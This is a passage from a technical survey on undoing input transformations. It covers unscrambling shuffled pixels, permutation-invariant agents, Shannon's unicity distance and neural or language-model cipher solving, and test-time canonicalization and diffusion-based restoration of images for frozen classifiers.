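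Even a perfect result may be mirrored along either axis, and the axes may be swapped. For an image, this leaves eight possible orientations. As with ICA, the argument for sharpness fails for Gaussian data, because it requires the curvature of the log-density to vary between inputs.

### How well the method restores images

For their main test, Efe and Ozakin padded MNIST digits with blank pixels, cut out patches at random positions and shuffled the pixels. The random positions roughly satisfy the assumption that statistics are the same everywhere, which ordinary centred digits violate. They scored each restored image by its correlation with the original. The strongest competitor was Le Roux and colleagues' method with Isomap replaced by a newer algorithm, UMAP.

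| Data | Symmetry method | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| 15×15 patches, pixels shuffled | 0.995 | 0.790 |
| 27×27 patches, pixels shuffled | 0.947 | 0.702 |
| 15×15 patches, bits shuffled | 0.944 | – |
| 27×27 patches, bits shuffled | 0.941 | – |

The competitor had an advantage, since it searched only for pixel positions, whereas the symmetry method searched a much larger family of linear maps.

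The bit-shuffled tests represented each pixel as eight binary digits and shuffled the digits across the whole image, so the method also had to infer which digits belonged to the same pixel and how much weight to give each one. It gave more weight to more significant digits, but the weight grew by a factor of about 1.36 per digit instead of the correct factor of 2.

The advantage was larger when each wire carried a mixture of values. In a test on artificial waveforms made of Gaussian pulses, a sine transform replaced each value with a weighted sum of all the values. The symmetry method's reconstructions had a correlation of 0.98 with the original waveforms, compared with 0.43 for the best competitor. The method also worked on recordings of 110 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse looked at striped patterns. It arranged the recordings in a circle that matched the angle of the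 stripes, with a circular correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.55 for Isomap.

Removing one term at a time shows how much the method depends on each. These tests used two kinds of artificial waveform and no images:

| Term removed | Correlation, Legendre waveforms | Correlation, Gaussian waveforms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.981 | 0.850 |
| Stationarity | 0.012 | 0.031 |
| Resolution | 0.010 | 0.013 |
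| Information | 0.009 | 0.932 |

The method fails on both kinds of transformation without stationarity or resolution. The information term is essential for one kind and slightly harmful for the other, so it seems mainly useful for preventing collapse.

The method is slow to train. Training on 500,000 patches of shuffled pixels took 41 hours for small patches and 132 hours for large ones. If the hidden signal only partly fits the method's assumptions, the network may also distort the signal to make it fit.

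### A new shuffle for every image

All of these methods combine evidence from many images, so the images must share the same shuffle. Collecting more images does not help if each one has its own random shuffle. If the wiring changes once a day, a camera has plenty of time to collect the few hundred images that the correlation methods need.

In the four-pixel example, reshuffling the pixels each time makes every pair of wires carry every pair of pixels equally often. Every correlation in the table then becomes 0.70, the average of the original six, so the pixels' order can't be recovered from the table.

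A system also cannot unscramble each image separately by making it as smooth as possible, because sorting a photograph's pixels by brightness would probably produce a smoother image than the original. Any arrangement of the same pixel values could have been the original, and the only reason to prefer one is how common it is among unscrambled images.

The only information left about the original is how many pixels have each value. These counts help a little in predicting the label, since a handwritten 1 usually has less ink than an 8, but most of the information is gone, so the Bayes error rises.

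### Pixels with no structure

A fixed shuffle is also unrecoverable if the pixels are independent and all have the same distribution, like the static on an old television. Every shuffle of such pixels is a distribution-preserving map, so it leaves every statistic unchanged, including the correlations between different pixels, which are all zero.

As with the two-signal sensor with crossed wires, the images keep all the information about the label, but a system cannot work out the wiring from them alone. A single anchor would be enough if all its pixel values were different, because the system could then trace each value from its old position to its new one.

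Scrambled pixels can be recoverable even when their values are independent. If every pixel had a different average brightness and the system had stored those averages, it could use them to match the wires to the pixels one at a time.

### Restored images and frozen classifiers

None of these experiments tested whether unscrambling restores the accuracy of a classifier trained on ordinary images and then frozen. Le Roux and colleagues measured the positions of pixels, Rahman and Nemenman measured the distances between them, and Efe and Ozakin measured the similarity of restored images to the originals.

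Dao and colleagues measured classification accuracy, but they trained the classifier on the unscrambled images. If those images had all come back mirrored, the classifier could have learned to classify mirrored images, which a frozen classifier cannot do.

Efe and Ozakin score each image in whichever of the eight orientations fits best and ignore the sign of the correlation. An upside-down 6 or a photographic negative could therefore score a perfect 1, although a frozen digit classifier would probably get it wrong. Even in the right orientation, a correlation of 0.947 leaves about 10% of the variation in pixel values unexplained, and some classifiers may depend on the missing detail.

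Eight orientations and two signs leave only 16 candidates, and a system that stored statistics from training could compare each restored image with them. This would probably work for MNIST digits, because they have a dark background and their top halves differ from their bottom halves. For photographs of animals, a mirror image may be almost as common as the original and so hard to rule out, but mirroring seldom changes the label.

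### Agents that tolerate rewired inputs

An agent that acts in the world gets evidence that still images lack. Suppose an agent balancing a pole on a cart receives four readings in an unknown order: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and rate of turning. The cart's velocity predicts how its position will change at the next step, and pushing the cart to the right immediately changes its velocity. A few steps may therefore be enough to work out which reading is which.

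In *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, Tang and Ha (2021) built agents in which each input has its own copy of the same small network. The copies communicate through attention, which weights messages by their content. The agents could still do their task when the order of the inputs changed several times during an episode.

Pedersen and Risi (2022), in *Minimal Neural Network Models for Permutation Invariant Agents*, replaced attention with a simple average. If input $i$ has the value $x_i$ and its copy of the network has the memory $s_i$, the rest of the agent receives

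$$m=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}g(x_i,s_i).$$

The same function $g$ processes every input, so no learned weight is tied to a particular input. If the inputs swap places mid-episode, each copy of $g$ still holds a memory of a different sensor's readings. In the pole-balancing task, the copies quickly switched roles after such a swap.

Pedersen and Risi trained all their agents with the inputs in one fixed order and then tested them with random orders. Some average scores for pole balancing, where the maximum is 500, are:

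| Agent | One random order per episode | New order every 100 steps | New order every 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared units with memory | 485 | 489 | 482 |
| Shared units without memory | 496 | 495 | 496 |
| Ordinary recurrent network | 173 | 73 | 23 |

The agent without memory did as well as the one with memory, so this task does not require an agent to identify its inputs over time. Some rules work whatever order the inputs arrive in, such as one that depends only on the sum of the readings. But agents without memory were much harder to train and often found no solution within the 5,000-generation limit. Pedersen and Risi expect memory to matter more when the readings have similar ranges. They also point out that Tang and Ha's agents needed their own previous outputs as an extra input, which fits the idea that actions help to identify the sensors.

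Rewired outputs are harder to handle. After an agent's outputs are shuffled, its next action is effectively random, and it has to try each output to find out what it does. An extended version of Pedersen and Risi's agent coped with shuffled inputs and outputs if the order stayed fixed for the whole episode, but it did worse the more often the order changed.

These agents' tolerance comes from a design chosen before training, so the approach cannot add it to an ordinary network that is already trained. The design would also work poorly for classifying still images. Without memory or actions, such an agent has information only about which values are present, the same information that remains when each image is shuffled differently.

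People can also adapt to some rewired inputs. In a well-known experiment, participants wore prism goggles that turned their view upside down, and surprisingly soon they could function normally. They had much more information than a stream of unlabelled images. They could move their heads, reach for objects, and feel where their hands were, so touch could help anchor what they saw. The goggles also kept neighbouring points next to each other, so the experiment does not show that a person could adapt to a random shuffle.

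## Substitution ciphers and language models

A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter with another and keeps the same replacements throughout a message. Like a fixed shuffle of pixels, it is invertible, so it destroys no information. Its key, the table of replacements, is one of 26! possible orders of the alphabet, or about $4\times10^{26}$. For text, we can estimate how much ciphertext a system needs before only one key gives a plausible message.

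### How many letters determine the key

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, Claude Shannon (1949) called this amount the unicity distance and showed that it is roughly the uncertainty about the key divided by the redundancy per letter.

If all keys are equally likely, the uncertainty about the key is $H(K)=\log_2(26!)\approx 88.4$ bits. The redundancy $D$ is the difference between the maximum information a letter could carry and the average for English text. A letter chosen at random from 26 carries $\log_2 26\approx4.7$ bits. A letter of English carries only about 1.5 bits, because the letters before it make it partly predictable (a "u" after a "q" adds almost nothing), so $D\approx3.2$ bits per letter.

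There are $2^{4.7N}$ strings of $N$ letters, but only about $2^{1.5N}$ of them are plausible English. If a wrong key turns the ciphertext into a random string, the result looks like English with probability $2^{-3.2N}$. The expected number of wrong keys that produce plausible English is therefore about

$$2^{H(K)}\cdot2^{-ND}=2^{\,88.4-3.2N}.$$

The expected number of wrong keys that give plausible text falls to one at $N=H(K)/D=88.4/3.2\approx28$ letters. It is about 20 million with 20 letters and about $10^{-12}$ with 40.

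Shannon's own estimate was about 30 letters. He used a lower redundancy, about 2.3 bits, and too low a value for $\log_{10}(26!)$, 20 instead of 26.6. The two differences nearly cancel.

The unicity distance grows as redundancy falls, and it is infinite when $D=0$. If the letters of a message are independent and equally common, every key gives an equally plausible reading, however long the message is. Every permutation of the alphabet then preserves the distribution, as does every shuffle of the pixels in television static. Shannon also described "ideal" ciphers, which leave many plausible readings however much text an attacker collects, but he noted that they are complex and sensitive to transmission errors.

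### Reading a message without the whole key

A substitution cipher preserves which positions hold the same letter. EYE and DID have the same pattern of repetition, so either could produce the ciphertext XQX, but TOO could not. Lin (2024), in *Revisiting Unicity Distance*, proves that this pattern is all that the ciphertext reveals about the message. Choosing between EYE and DID requires knowledge of the language or the context.

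Lin tested the 28-letter estimate on six English novels. He removed spaces and punctuation, took every distinct passage of each length, and counted how many had a pattern that no other passage shared. At 18 letters, 99.2% of the 2.8 million passages had a unique pattern.

The classical estimate is higher partly because it counts wrong keys, including many that give the right message. An 18-letter passage leaves at least eight letters of the alphabet unused, so at least $8!=40{,}320$ keys decrypt it correctly, and a system that only needs to read the message can use any of them.

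The 18-letter result also depends on knowing that the message comes from one of six books. In a similar-sized list of random strings, over 99% have a unique pattern at 21 letters, even though the letters have no redundancy. The patterns are unique because the list excludes nearly every possible string. A reader who has to consider any English sentence would presumably need more than 18 letters.

### Enough evidence, too much work

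The unicity distance measures how much ciphertext is needed to determine the key uniquely, but it doesn't account for the computation required to find it. A computer that tried a billion keys per second would need about 13 billion years to try all 26! keys.

Practical solvers rely on a partly correct key giving partly readable text. A program can guess a key from letter frequencies, swap two letters in it, and keep the swap if the decrypted text looks more like English. Shannon pointed out that two ciphers with equally large keys may need the same amount of text for a unique solution but very different amounts of work. He advised designers to make each ciphertext symbol depend on a large part of the key, which makes it harder to recover the key one piece at a time.

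### A network trained to solve ciphers

A neural network can learn the search in advance. In *ALICE*, Shen and Smith (2025) trained an 85-million-parameter transformer on English quotations, each encrypted with a random key and paired with its correct plaintext. At test time, the network receives only a ciphertext encrypted with an unfamiliar key and decodes it in a single pass, without changing its weights.

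The standard version averages its internal representations of all the occurrences of a cipher letter, so it always decodes that letter the same way. It may still decode two different cipher letters as the same plaintext letter. A second version enforces a one-to-one mapping:

1. The network produces a square table of scores, with a row for each cipher symbol and a column for each plaintext symbol.
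2. During training, it adds random noise to the scores, divides them by a constant, and takes exponentials to make them positive.
3. It rescales the rows to sum to 1, then the columns, and repeats this six times. The result is an approximate permutation that can change gradually, so gradient descent can train it.
4. At test time, it chooses the one-to-one assignment with the highest total score.

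For example, suppose the cipher letters Q and Z can stand only for E and T. After step 2, Q has a value of 8 for E and 1 for T, while Z has 2 for E and 1 for T. Considered separately, both letters would be decoded as E. Repeated rescaling moves the table towards a probability of two thirds for Q as E and two thirds for Z as T, so E goes to Q, which has the higher ratio of E to T.

The median share of wrong characters depends on message length. The ranges in parentheses run from the 16th to the 84th percentile of messages:

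| Length in characters | Standard version | One-to-one version |
|---|---|---|
| Under 32 | 5.9% (0–29.3%) | 7.1% (0–39.1%) |
| 32–64 | 0% (0–4.9%) | 0% (0–5.7%) |
| 64–128 | 0% (0–0%) | 0% (0–0.9%) |
| Over 128 | 0% (0–0%) | 0% (0–0%) |

On texts shorter than 128 characters, the two versions had average error rates of 1.09% and 1.27%, compared with 7.68% for the best earlier neural method. The cipher leaves spaces and punctuation unchanged, and they count as correct characters, so the error rate per letter is somewhat higher than these figures. Visible word boundaries also make the problem easier than in Lin's experiment.

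Shen and Smith attribute the errors on messages under about 30 characters to the unicity distance, but the solver's weaknesses also contribute. The standard version decoded SIMPLICITY SAVES STRENGTH as SIMPLICITY SOUES STRENGTH. The ciphertext gives little evidence for A and V, which each occur only once, and SAKES or SAFES would fit it equally well. But SOUES is not a word, and a better solver would have rejected it.

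The network needed surprisingly few keys in training to generalize to new ones. Shen and Smith varied the number of keys for the standard version while keeping the number of training examples fixed. With 1,500 keys, the network decoded messages encrypted with new keys almost perfectly. With 1,000 or fewer, it fitted the training data faster but did not generalize well, which suggests that it had memorized the keys.

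The network had seen every part of a new key many times, though never in that combination. There are only 676 pairings of a cipher letter with a plaintext letter, and each one occurs in about 58 of 1,500 random keys. This makes the result less strange than it looks, even though those 1,500 keys are only $3.7\times10^{-24}$ of all possible keys.

Training on a narrower set of keys can produce a solver that works only for that set. In *Attention-Augmented LSTMs for Automatic Homophonic Ciphertext Decipherment*, Bruton, Beloucif and Megyesi (2026) trained a recurrent network to solve ciphers that hide letter frequencies by giving each letter several possible codes. The keys for the training messages all drew on one shared pool of codes. The network was nearly perfect on other messages that used this pool, including short and noisy ones, but failed on codes from outside it. It had apparently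 learned what the shared codes stood for, but not how to work out new ones.

### Consistent and random substitutions in a prompt

In-context learning is a large language model's ability to adapt to a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this ability extends to text in which many words have been replaced.

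Fang and colleagues replaced tokens (the words and pieces of words a language model processes) in two ways. The consistent version always replaces a given token with the same one, so "school" might become "apple" everywhere. The random version picks a new replacement each time "school" occurs, so there is no mapping to learn. Both versions replace the same tokens and leave the rest of the text unchanged. They exchanged only tokens that are about equally common, to limit the effect of word frequency.

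Each prompt contained example inputs with their correct answers, followed by a test input. Where possible, Fang and colleagues chose examples that contained the same replaced tokens as the test input. The prompts never paired an original sentence with its ciphered version, so they contained no anchors. But the correct answers are labels, so this setting is easier than test-time adaptation from unlabelled inputs.

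The four tasks were judging whether film reviews (SST-2) and Amazon reviews are positive, choosing the best ending for a passage (HellaSwag), and working out what a missing word refers to (WinoGrande). With 20 examples, accuracy changed as follows from the random to the consistent version:

| Task, share of vocabulary replaced | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
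| SST-2, 50% | 58.3 → 63.1% | 69.0 → 73.5% | 67.7 → 72.7% | 70.5 → 74.2% |
| Amazon, 60% | 64.7 → 72.3% | 72.6 → 77.9% | 77.2 → 80.2% | 80.8 → 85.0% |
| HellaSwag, 30% | 29.7 → 31.9% | 52.8 → 62.3% | 25.9 → 26.1% | 37.1 → 36.6% |
| WinoGrande, 10% | 53.7 → 55.5% | 61.3 → 62.5% | 53.4 → 53.1% | 63.5 → 63.5% |

Consistency helped in 13 of the 16 cases, usually by a few points. Guessing would score 25% on HellaSwag and about 50% on the other tasks, so some of these models could hardly do the task.

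For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap on Amazon reviews grew from 4.7 points with 5 examples to 10.1 points with 50. More examples made little difference on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. A 70-billion-parameter Llama was more accurate on both kinds of substitution, but its gap between them was no larger overall.

A model is unlikely to decode the cipher completely from these prompts. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and a replaced token could stand for any of thousands of equally common ones, so each adds roughly 12 bits of uncertainty. Eight such tokens add more uncertainty than the entire key of a letter cipher, and 20 reviews contain far more than eight.

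Fang and colleagues also looked for signs of decoding inside Llama 3.1 8B. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to its earlier layers to get each layer's ranking of possible next tokens. Just before each replaced token, they compared the ranks of the original and its substitute. With consistent substitutions, the original ranked higher at first, but after several occurrences the substitute overtook it in the deeper layers. Random substitutions produced no such trend.

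This shows that the model learned to predict the substitutes, but it may not have connected them with the original meanings. Language models often repeat words that have already appeared in a prompt, and the random version had no consistent substitute to repeat.

### Decoding and other ways to use consistency

A model can classify many ciphered inputs without decoding them. Gemma 2 reached 80.8% accuracy on Amazon reviews even with random, irreversible substitutions. It could still use the unreplaced words and what it had learned about reviews in training. High accuracy on ciphered text is therefore weak evidence of decoding, and the gap in accuracy between reversible and random substitutions is more informative.

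Both versions keep the same words and labels, so neither these cues alone nor memorized answers to the test questions can explain a consistent gap. The models must be using the fact that the same replacement recurs.

However, a model can use the consistency of the substitution without recovering the original words. If "apple" keeps appearing in reviews labelled negative, a model can treat it as a negative word without working out that it means "broken". This shortcut would not help on HellaSwag, where the answers are option numbers, but a model could match words between the question and the options. In one of Fang and colleagues' examples, "titled" replaces "piano" in both the question and the correct ending. Random substitution would usually remove that match.

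Language models can also use grammar after a substitution. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) replaced English words one-to-one with nonsense words. Models still did better with grammars based on nested phrases, as in natural languages, than with artificial ones based on word positions, though the advantage was smaller than with real words. Many of the same neurons were important for both real and nonsense words. Models therefore seem to apply some of the processing they learned from ordinary text to unfamiliar words without translating them first.

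Most plausibly, the models combine remembered patterns with some learning from the prompt, which may include partial decoding. Fang and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to separate learning from retrieval perfectly. A stronger test of decoding would put unlabelled ciphered text in the prompt and check whether the model can interpret replaced words that never appear in a labelled example.

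### Letter ciphers as unfamiliar languages

General-purpose language models have had more trouble with letter ciphers. Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *RASHID*, applied substitution ciphers to ten languages, including French, Turkish and Hindi, and presented the enciphered text to models as new languages. The ciphers replaced vowels only with vowels and consonants only with consonants.

Given only a ciphered passage, GPT-5.1 produced translations unrelated to it. A dictionary, three example translations and notes on grammar improved its translations into English, but the quality remained low. Bafna and colleagues used an automatic metric that gives the worst possible score to any translation with a critical error. With all these aids, only 11.9% of translations into English and 1% of translations into the ciphered languages scored better than that. Step-by-step instructions to decipher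 the text before translating it did not work either.

Lack of evidence is probably not the reason. Replacing vowels only with vowels and consonants only with consonants reduces the key to about 72 bits for an alphabet with 5 vowels and 21 consonants. At English levels of redundancy, about 23 letters would determine that key, and the test passages were whole paragraphs. The prompts also included a glossary of names in their ciphered spelling, which could have revealed part of the key.

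Letter ciphers are probably hard for language models partly because the models process tokens, which often contain several letters. Fang and colleagues' substitutions kept tokens whole, but a letter cipher breaks familiar words into unfamiliar tokens. ALICE avoids this by processing one character at a time. Shen and Smith suggest the same explanation for GPT-5's failure on their SIMPLICITY SAVES STRENGTH example. In one attempt GPT-5 answered UNDERSTAND YOUR LIMITS, which has the wrong word lengths, and in another it gave up.

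Newer models have overtaken GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so these failures do not establish a limit for current systems. A model that can run code could also use an ordinary cipher-solving program.

Bafna and colleagues also tested three other tasks in the ciphered languages: answering knowledge questions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and choosing the ending of a story. Adding the dictionary and other aids directly to the prompt did not always help. The model did better on all three tasks when it first used the aids to translate the input and then worked from the translation.

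## Transforming the input back before classifying it

A system can handle distribution shift by changing the input instead of the model. For example, a model can translate a ciphered question before answering it. Similarly, an image system can rotate an upside-down photograph or remove the noise from a grainy one before passing it to a frozen classifier. The system processes each image separately, so batch size and the order of the images don't affect the results.

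### Trying candidate corrections

Canonicalization converts every input to a standard version, such as an upright one. The system applies each candidate correction $t$ from a set $\mathcal{T}$ to the received image $x$, scores how unusual each result looks, and classifies the least unusual one:

$$t^*=\arg\min_{t\in\mathcal{T}}E\big(t(x)\big),\qquad \hat y=f\big(t^*(x)\big).$$

The score $E$, called an energy, is low for typical images. Suppose a photograph of a dog arrives turned 90° clockwise, and the candidates are the four quarter-turns:

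| Correction | Result | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Dog turned 90° clockwise | 7.1 |
| 90° anticlockwise | Upright dog | 2.3 |
| 180° | Dog turned 90° anticlockwise | 6.8 |
| 90° clockwise | Upside-down dog | 5.9 |

The system classifies the upright dog. If the photograph had arrived upside down, the corrections would have produced the same four pictures in a different order, and the system would have selected the same one. The system therefore gives the same answer for all four orientations, whatever the energy function. But that answer may be wrong, since an energy function that favoured upside-down dogs would just as consistently give the classifier an upside-down dog.

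### Learning which version to prefer

In 2023, Kaba and colleagues proposed learning the energy function together with the classifier. Panigrahi and Mondal (2024), in *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance*, describe this as a replacement for rules designed by hand for each kind of transformation.

Training can settle on any consistent orientation, but a pretrained classifier works best on upright images. *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models* (Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) therefore added a penalty that pulls the chosen orientation towards the usual one in the training data. *CP²* (2025) calls this penalty the canonicalization prior.

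The following accuracies are for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The rotated images are turned by random multiples of 45°.

| Method | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Training with tilts of up to 10° | 97.0% | 57.8% |
| Training with all rotations | 94.9% | 90.1% |
| Learned canonicalization | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| Learned canonicalization with the prior | 96.1% | 95.1% |

The last row comes from a rerun by Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*.

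### Scoring candidates with foundation models

Singhal and colleagues' own method, FoCal, does not train a canonicalizer. It gets its energy from two large pretrained models. The first is CLIP, which measures the similarity $s_c$ between an image and the name of each class $c$. In the classification tests, the energy was

$$E_{\text{CLIP}}=\operatorname{mean}_c s_c-\tfrac12\max_c s_c,$$

which is low when an image closely resembles one class and has little in common with the others. The second is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that learned to remove noise from pictures. FoCal adds noise to a candidate and measures how badly the generator predicts that noise. In a test of rotation estimates, CLIP alone chose the right angle 68.9% of the time, Stable Diffusion 82.7%, and the two together 89.5%.

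To save computation, Singhal and colleagues used only CLIP's energy for rotated ImageNet photographs:

| Classifier | Upright images | Rotated images | Rotated images, angle known |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3 → 64.4% | 49.0 → 62.4% | 70.8% |
| Vision transformer | 79.4 → 72.7% | 58.8 → 71.2% | 77.4% |
| CLIP | 77.1 → 75.2% | 67.0 → 73.9% | 75.3% |

Even with a known angle, ResNet-50 does not get back to 73.3%, because rotating and cropping an image cuts off its corners.

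FoCal also makes mistakes on images that were already upright. With ResNet-50, it lowers accuracy by 8.9 points on upright images and raises it by 13.4 on rotated ones, so correcting every image helps overall only if more than about 40% of them arrive at random angles. For CLIP the threshold is about 22%. A system could skip the search for images that already look upright. In a preliminary test, comparing an image's energy with that of copies turned 90° each way detected upright images with 95% accuracy.

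Colour and contrast vary continuously, so FoCal cannot try every candidate. It uses Bayesian optimization, which chooses the next candidate based on the energies measured so far. This raised CLIP's accuracy by an average of 9.9 points on images with shifted colours and 4.1 points on images with altered contrast. The chosen colours are typical but not necessarily the original ones. On a colour-correction benchmark, FoCal's median error was 6.4°, compared with 1.3° for a specialized method.

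For changes of viewpoint, another generative model, TRELLIS, builds a three-dimensional object from one photograph and renders it from other angles. Singhal and colleagues tested this on video frames of real objects, choosing frames for which the classifier gave the correct class a probability below 30%. Accuracy rose from 5.7% to 49.5%, but rotating each frame by a random angle also raised it to 38.8%. The frames were chosen because the classifier did badly on them, so almost any change was likely to help.

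The search multiplies the cost of classifying an image:

| Transformation | Candidates | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 8 | 0.47 s |
| Contrast | 12 | 1.2 s |
| Colour | 35 | 5.2 s |
| Viewpoint | 61 | 13.3 s |

These times are for unoptimized code, and the viewpoint test used a newer graphics card than the others.

### Choosing the energy and the search

A classifier's confidence is convenient to use as the energy but often works poorly. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared about twenty scores designed to detect inputs unlike the training data. The best measured the distance between a candidate's features and those of stored training images. On rotated ImageNet objects pasted onto new backgrounds, ResNet-50's accuracy was 48.0% without correction, 48.3% with a confidence-based energy and 60.7%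 with a distance-based one.

Kim, Kaba and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling*, varied both the energy and the search. They distorted MNIST digits with affine transformations, which combine rotation, stretching, shearing and shifting. One energy was the classifier's confidence. The other came from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network trained on clean digits to estimate how probable an image is. The classifier's accuracy was 99.4% on clean digits and 55.5% on distorted ones. After correction it was:

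| Search | Confidence energy | VAE energy |
|---|---|---|
| ITS, a step-by-step search | 67.2% | 46.0% |
| FoCal's Bayesian optimization | 67.0% | 86.4% |
| TIED, Kim and colleagues' method | 82.6% | 97.0% |

TIED starts with a random transformation and adjusts it using smoothed versions of the energy, which gradually become more exact. The smoothing keeps the search from getting stuck in local minima. The VAE's better energy helps only with a suitable search method, since ITS with the VAE did worse than no correction.

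Lindner and colleagues found that methods that adjust one parameter at a time often reached lower energies than random search but classified fewer images correctly, so the lowest-energy version of an image is evidently not always the right one.

Training on the expected transformations still works better when possible. On MNIST digits with random rotation, shear and scaling, Lindner and colleagues' method reached 89.8% accuracy, compared with 98.7% for a network trained on such digits. On undistorted digits, the accuracies were 95.1% and 99.2%. To limit the drop in accuracy on ordinary inputs, they added a gate that corrects an image only if its energy exceeds a threshold and the correction lowers that energy. The gate recovers most of the lost accuracy but also skips some images that need correcting.

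Canonicalization also works for tasks where transforming the input should transform the output. Kim and colleagues applied TIED to a network that predicts how heat spreads in one dimension. They used known symmetries of the heat equation to move unfamiliar inputs into the network's training range, then applied the inverse transformation to its predictions. The error on the unfamiliar inputs fell from 0.690 to 0.043, compared with 0.011 on ordinary inputs.

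### A 6, a 9 and a half-turn

The search can succeed only if the candidates include the right correction. For example, no rotation will restore an image with shuffled pixels, but the search will still return whichever rotation has the lowest energy. In both FoCal and the method of Lindner and colleagues, the developer chooses the transformations.

The energy must also favour the right candidate, which is impossible to guarantee for a 6 and a 9. Suppose each 6 turned upside down is identical to some 9. A system that tries half-turns will compare the same two pictures whichever digit it receives, so it will give both digits the same label. If 6s and 9s each make up a tenth of the digits, it will misclassify a tenth of all digits even when none has been rotated. Real handwriting is less symmetrical, so the error rate would be lower.

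A single image can't settle the question, but knowing how often cameras are upside down helps. For a received shape $z$ that looks like a 9,

$$\frac{P(6\mid z)}{P(9\mid z)}=\frac{p(\text{6 of this shape})\;P(\text{half-turn})}{p(\text{9 of this shape})\;P(\text{no turn})}.$$

If the two shapes are equally common and one camera in a hundred is upside down, the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of a 9. Minimizing the energy alone ignores how likely each turn is. If $E$ approximates $-\log p(x)$, a system can account for this by minimizing $E(t(x))-\log P(t)$. Its answer would then depend on the image's orientation, which is an improvement here.

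If all the images in a batch share the same rotation, the other digits also provide evidence about how each digit was rotated. The system can then choose the one rotation $t$ that minimizes the batch's total energy, $\sum_i E(t(x_i))$.

Some classes have no usual orientation. Photographs of coins taken from above are about equally typical at every angle, so the choice of angle is arbitrary. This does little harm if the classifier learned from coins at all angles. An arbitrary choice matters more for road signs with arrows, because a half-turn changes "left" into "right" and both signs look typical.

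### Restoration with diffusion models

Noise and blur have no short list of possible inverses. Diffusion-driven adaptation (DDA), by Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, instead uses a diffusion model trained on the source images to produce a cleaner version of the test image:

1. Add random noise to the test image $x_0$, enough to hide much of the damage but not the main shapes.
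2. Let the diffusion model remove a little of the noise, giving a proposal $\tilde x_{t-1}$, and estimate the finished image $\hat x_0$.
3. Move the proposal so that the coarse structure of $\hat x_0$ stays close to that of the test image:
$$x_{t-1}=\tilde x_{t-1}-w\,\nabla\big\|\phi(x_0)-\phi(\hat x_0)\big\|.$$
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no added noise remains.
5. Classify both the original and restored images, and average the predicted probabilities.

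The filter $\phi$ removes fine detail by shrinking an image and enlarging it again, and $w$ sets the strength of the guidance. Without guidance, the model may change the object as well as the damage. DiffPure, an earlier method that doesn't use guidance, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 18.7% to 16.8%, whereas DDA raised it to 29.7%.

DDA is useful when a stream mixes corruptions. With all of ImageNet-C's corruptions shuffled together, ResNet-50's accuracy was 10.3% with re-estimated normalization statistics but stayed at 29.7% with DDA. DDA took 13.5 seconds per image. A faster sampler cut this to 2.4 seconds and lowered the accuracy to 27.0%. *Efficient Diffusion-Driven Corruption Editor for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reports a successor that is faster and more accurate than DDA.

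The benefit depends heavily on the corruption. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Everything to the Synthetic*, give these accuracies for ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network:

| Corruption | No restoration | DDA |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic distortion | 29.5% | 46.9% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 14.4% | 30.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 48.0% | 59.9% |
| Pixelation | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| Defocus blur | 32.4% | 30.7% |
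| Contrast | 52.0% | 48.1% |
| Brightness | 75.1% | 71.0% |
| Fog | 51.5% | 41.9% |

DDA does badly on fog and contrast, two of the corruptions that re-estimating normalization statistics corrects best. Fog covers large areas, so it passes through the filter $\phi$, and the guidance preserves it as part of the image's structure. Gao and colleagues also suggest that the diffusion model treats fog as natural because of its training data.

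The best guidance setting depends on the corruption. When Gao and colleagues raised the filter's shrinking factor from 2 to 8, so that it preserved less detail, ResNet-50's accuracy on restored images rose from 22.2% to 41.6% for elastic distortion but fell from 50.4% to 40.4% for shot noise.

For stronger classifiers, much of the benefit comes from averaging the predictions for the corrupted and restored images. Swin-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, scored 40.5% on the corrupted images, 38.6% on the restored ones and 44.5% when DDA combined the two predictions.

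### Restored images and the frozen classifier

A restored image can look normal to a person and still be outside the classifier's training distribution. Guo and colleagues ran DDA's restoration on clean ImageNet photographs. The restored images did not look noticeably different from the originals, but ConvNeXt-B's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 65.1%.

Their solution, synthetic-domain alignment (SDA), no longer keeps the classifier frozen. Before deployment, SDA generates labelled images, passes them through the same noising and denoising process, and fine-tunes the classifier on them. ConvNeXt-B then scored 70.6% on the restored clean photographs. On ImageNet-C, SDA averaged 51.9%, compared with 49.4% for DDA, but its accuracy on fog and contrast was still lower than with no restoration.

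Fine-tuning ResNet-50 on one generated image per class produced most of SDA's gain, which suggests that the classifier mainly learned the general look of generated images. But fine-tuning recovered only 5.5 of the 18.8 points that ConvNeXt-B lost on clean photographs, so restoration may also remove or alter details that matter for the label.

The problem also occurs in language models that accept images. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned one, LLaVA, to choose the class of a corrupted photograph from four options. DDA left its average accuracy unchanged at 91.2%, because gains on noise offset losses on other corruptions, including a fall from 89.5% to 75.8% on contrast.

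### Recovering detail and inventing it

Rotating a photograph upright keeps its content, apart from small losses at the corners and from resampling. Sharpening a blurred photograph requires guessing, because many sharp images could have produced the same blurred one. The diffusion model generates one plausible original, which may not be the real one. Gao and colleagues found that their model added details even to an undamaged photograph of a peacock.

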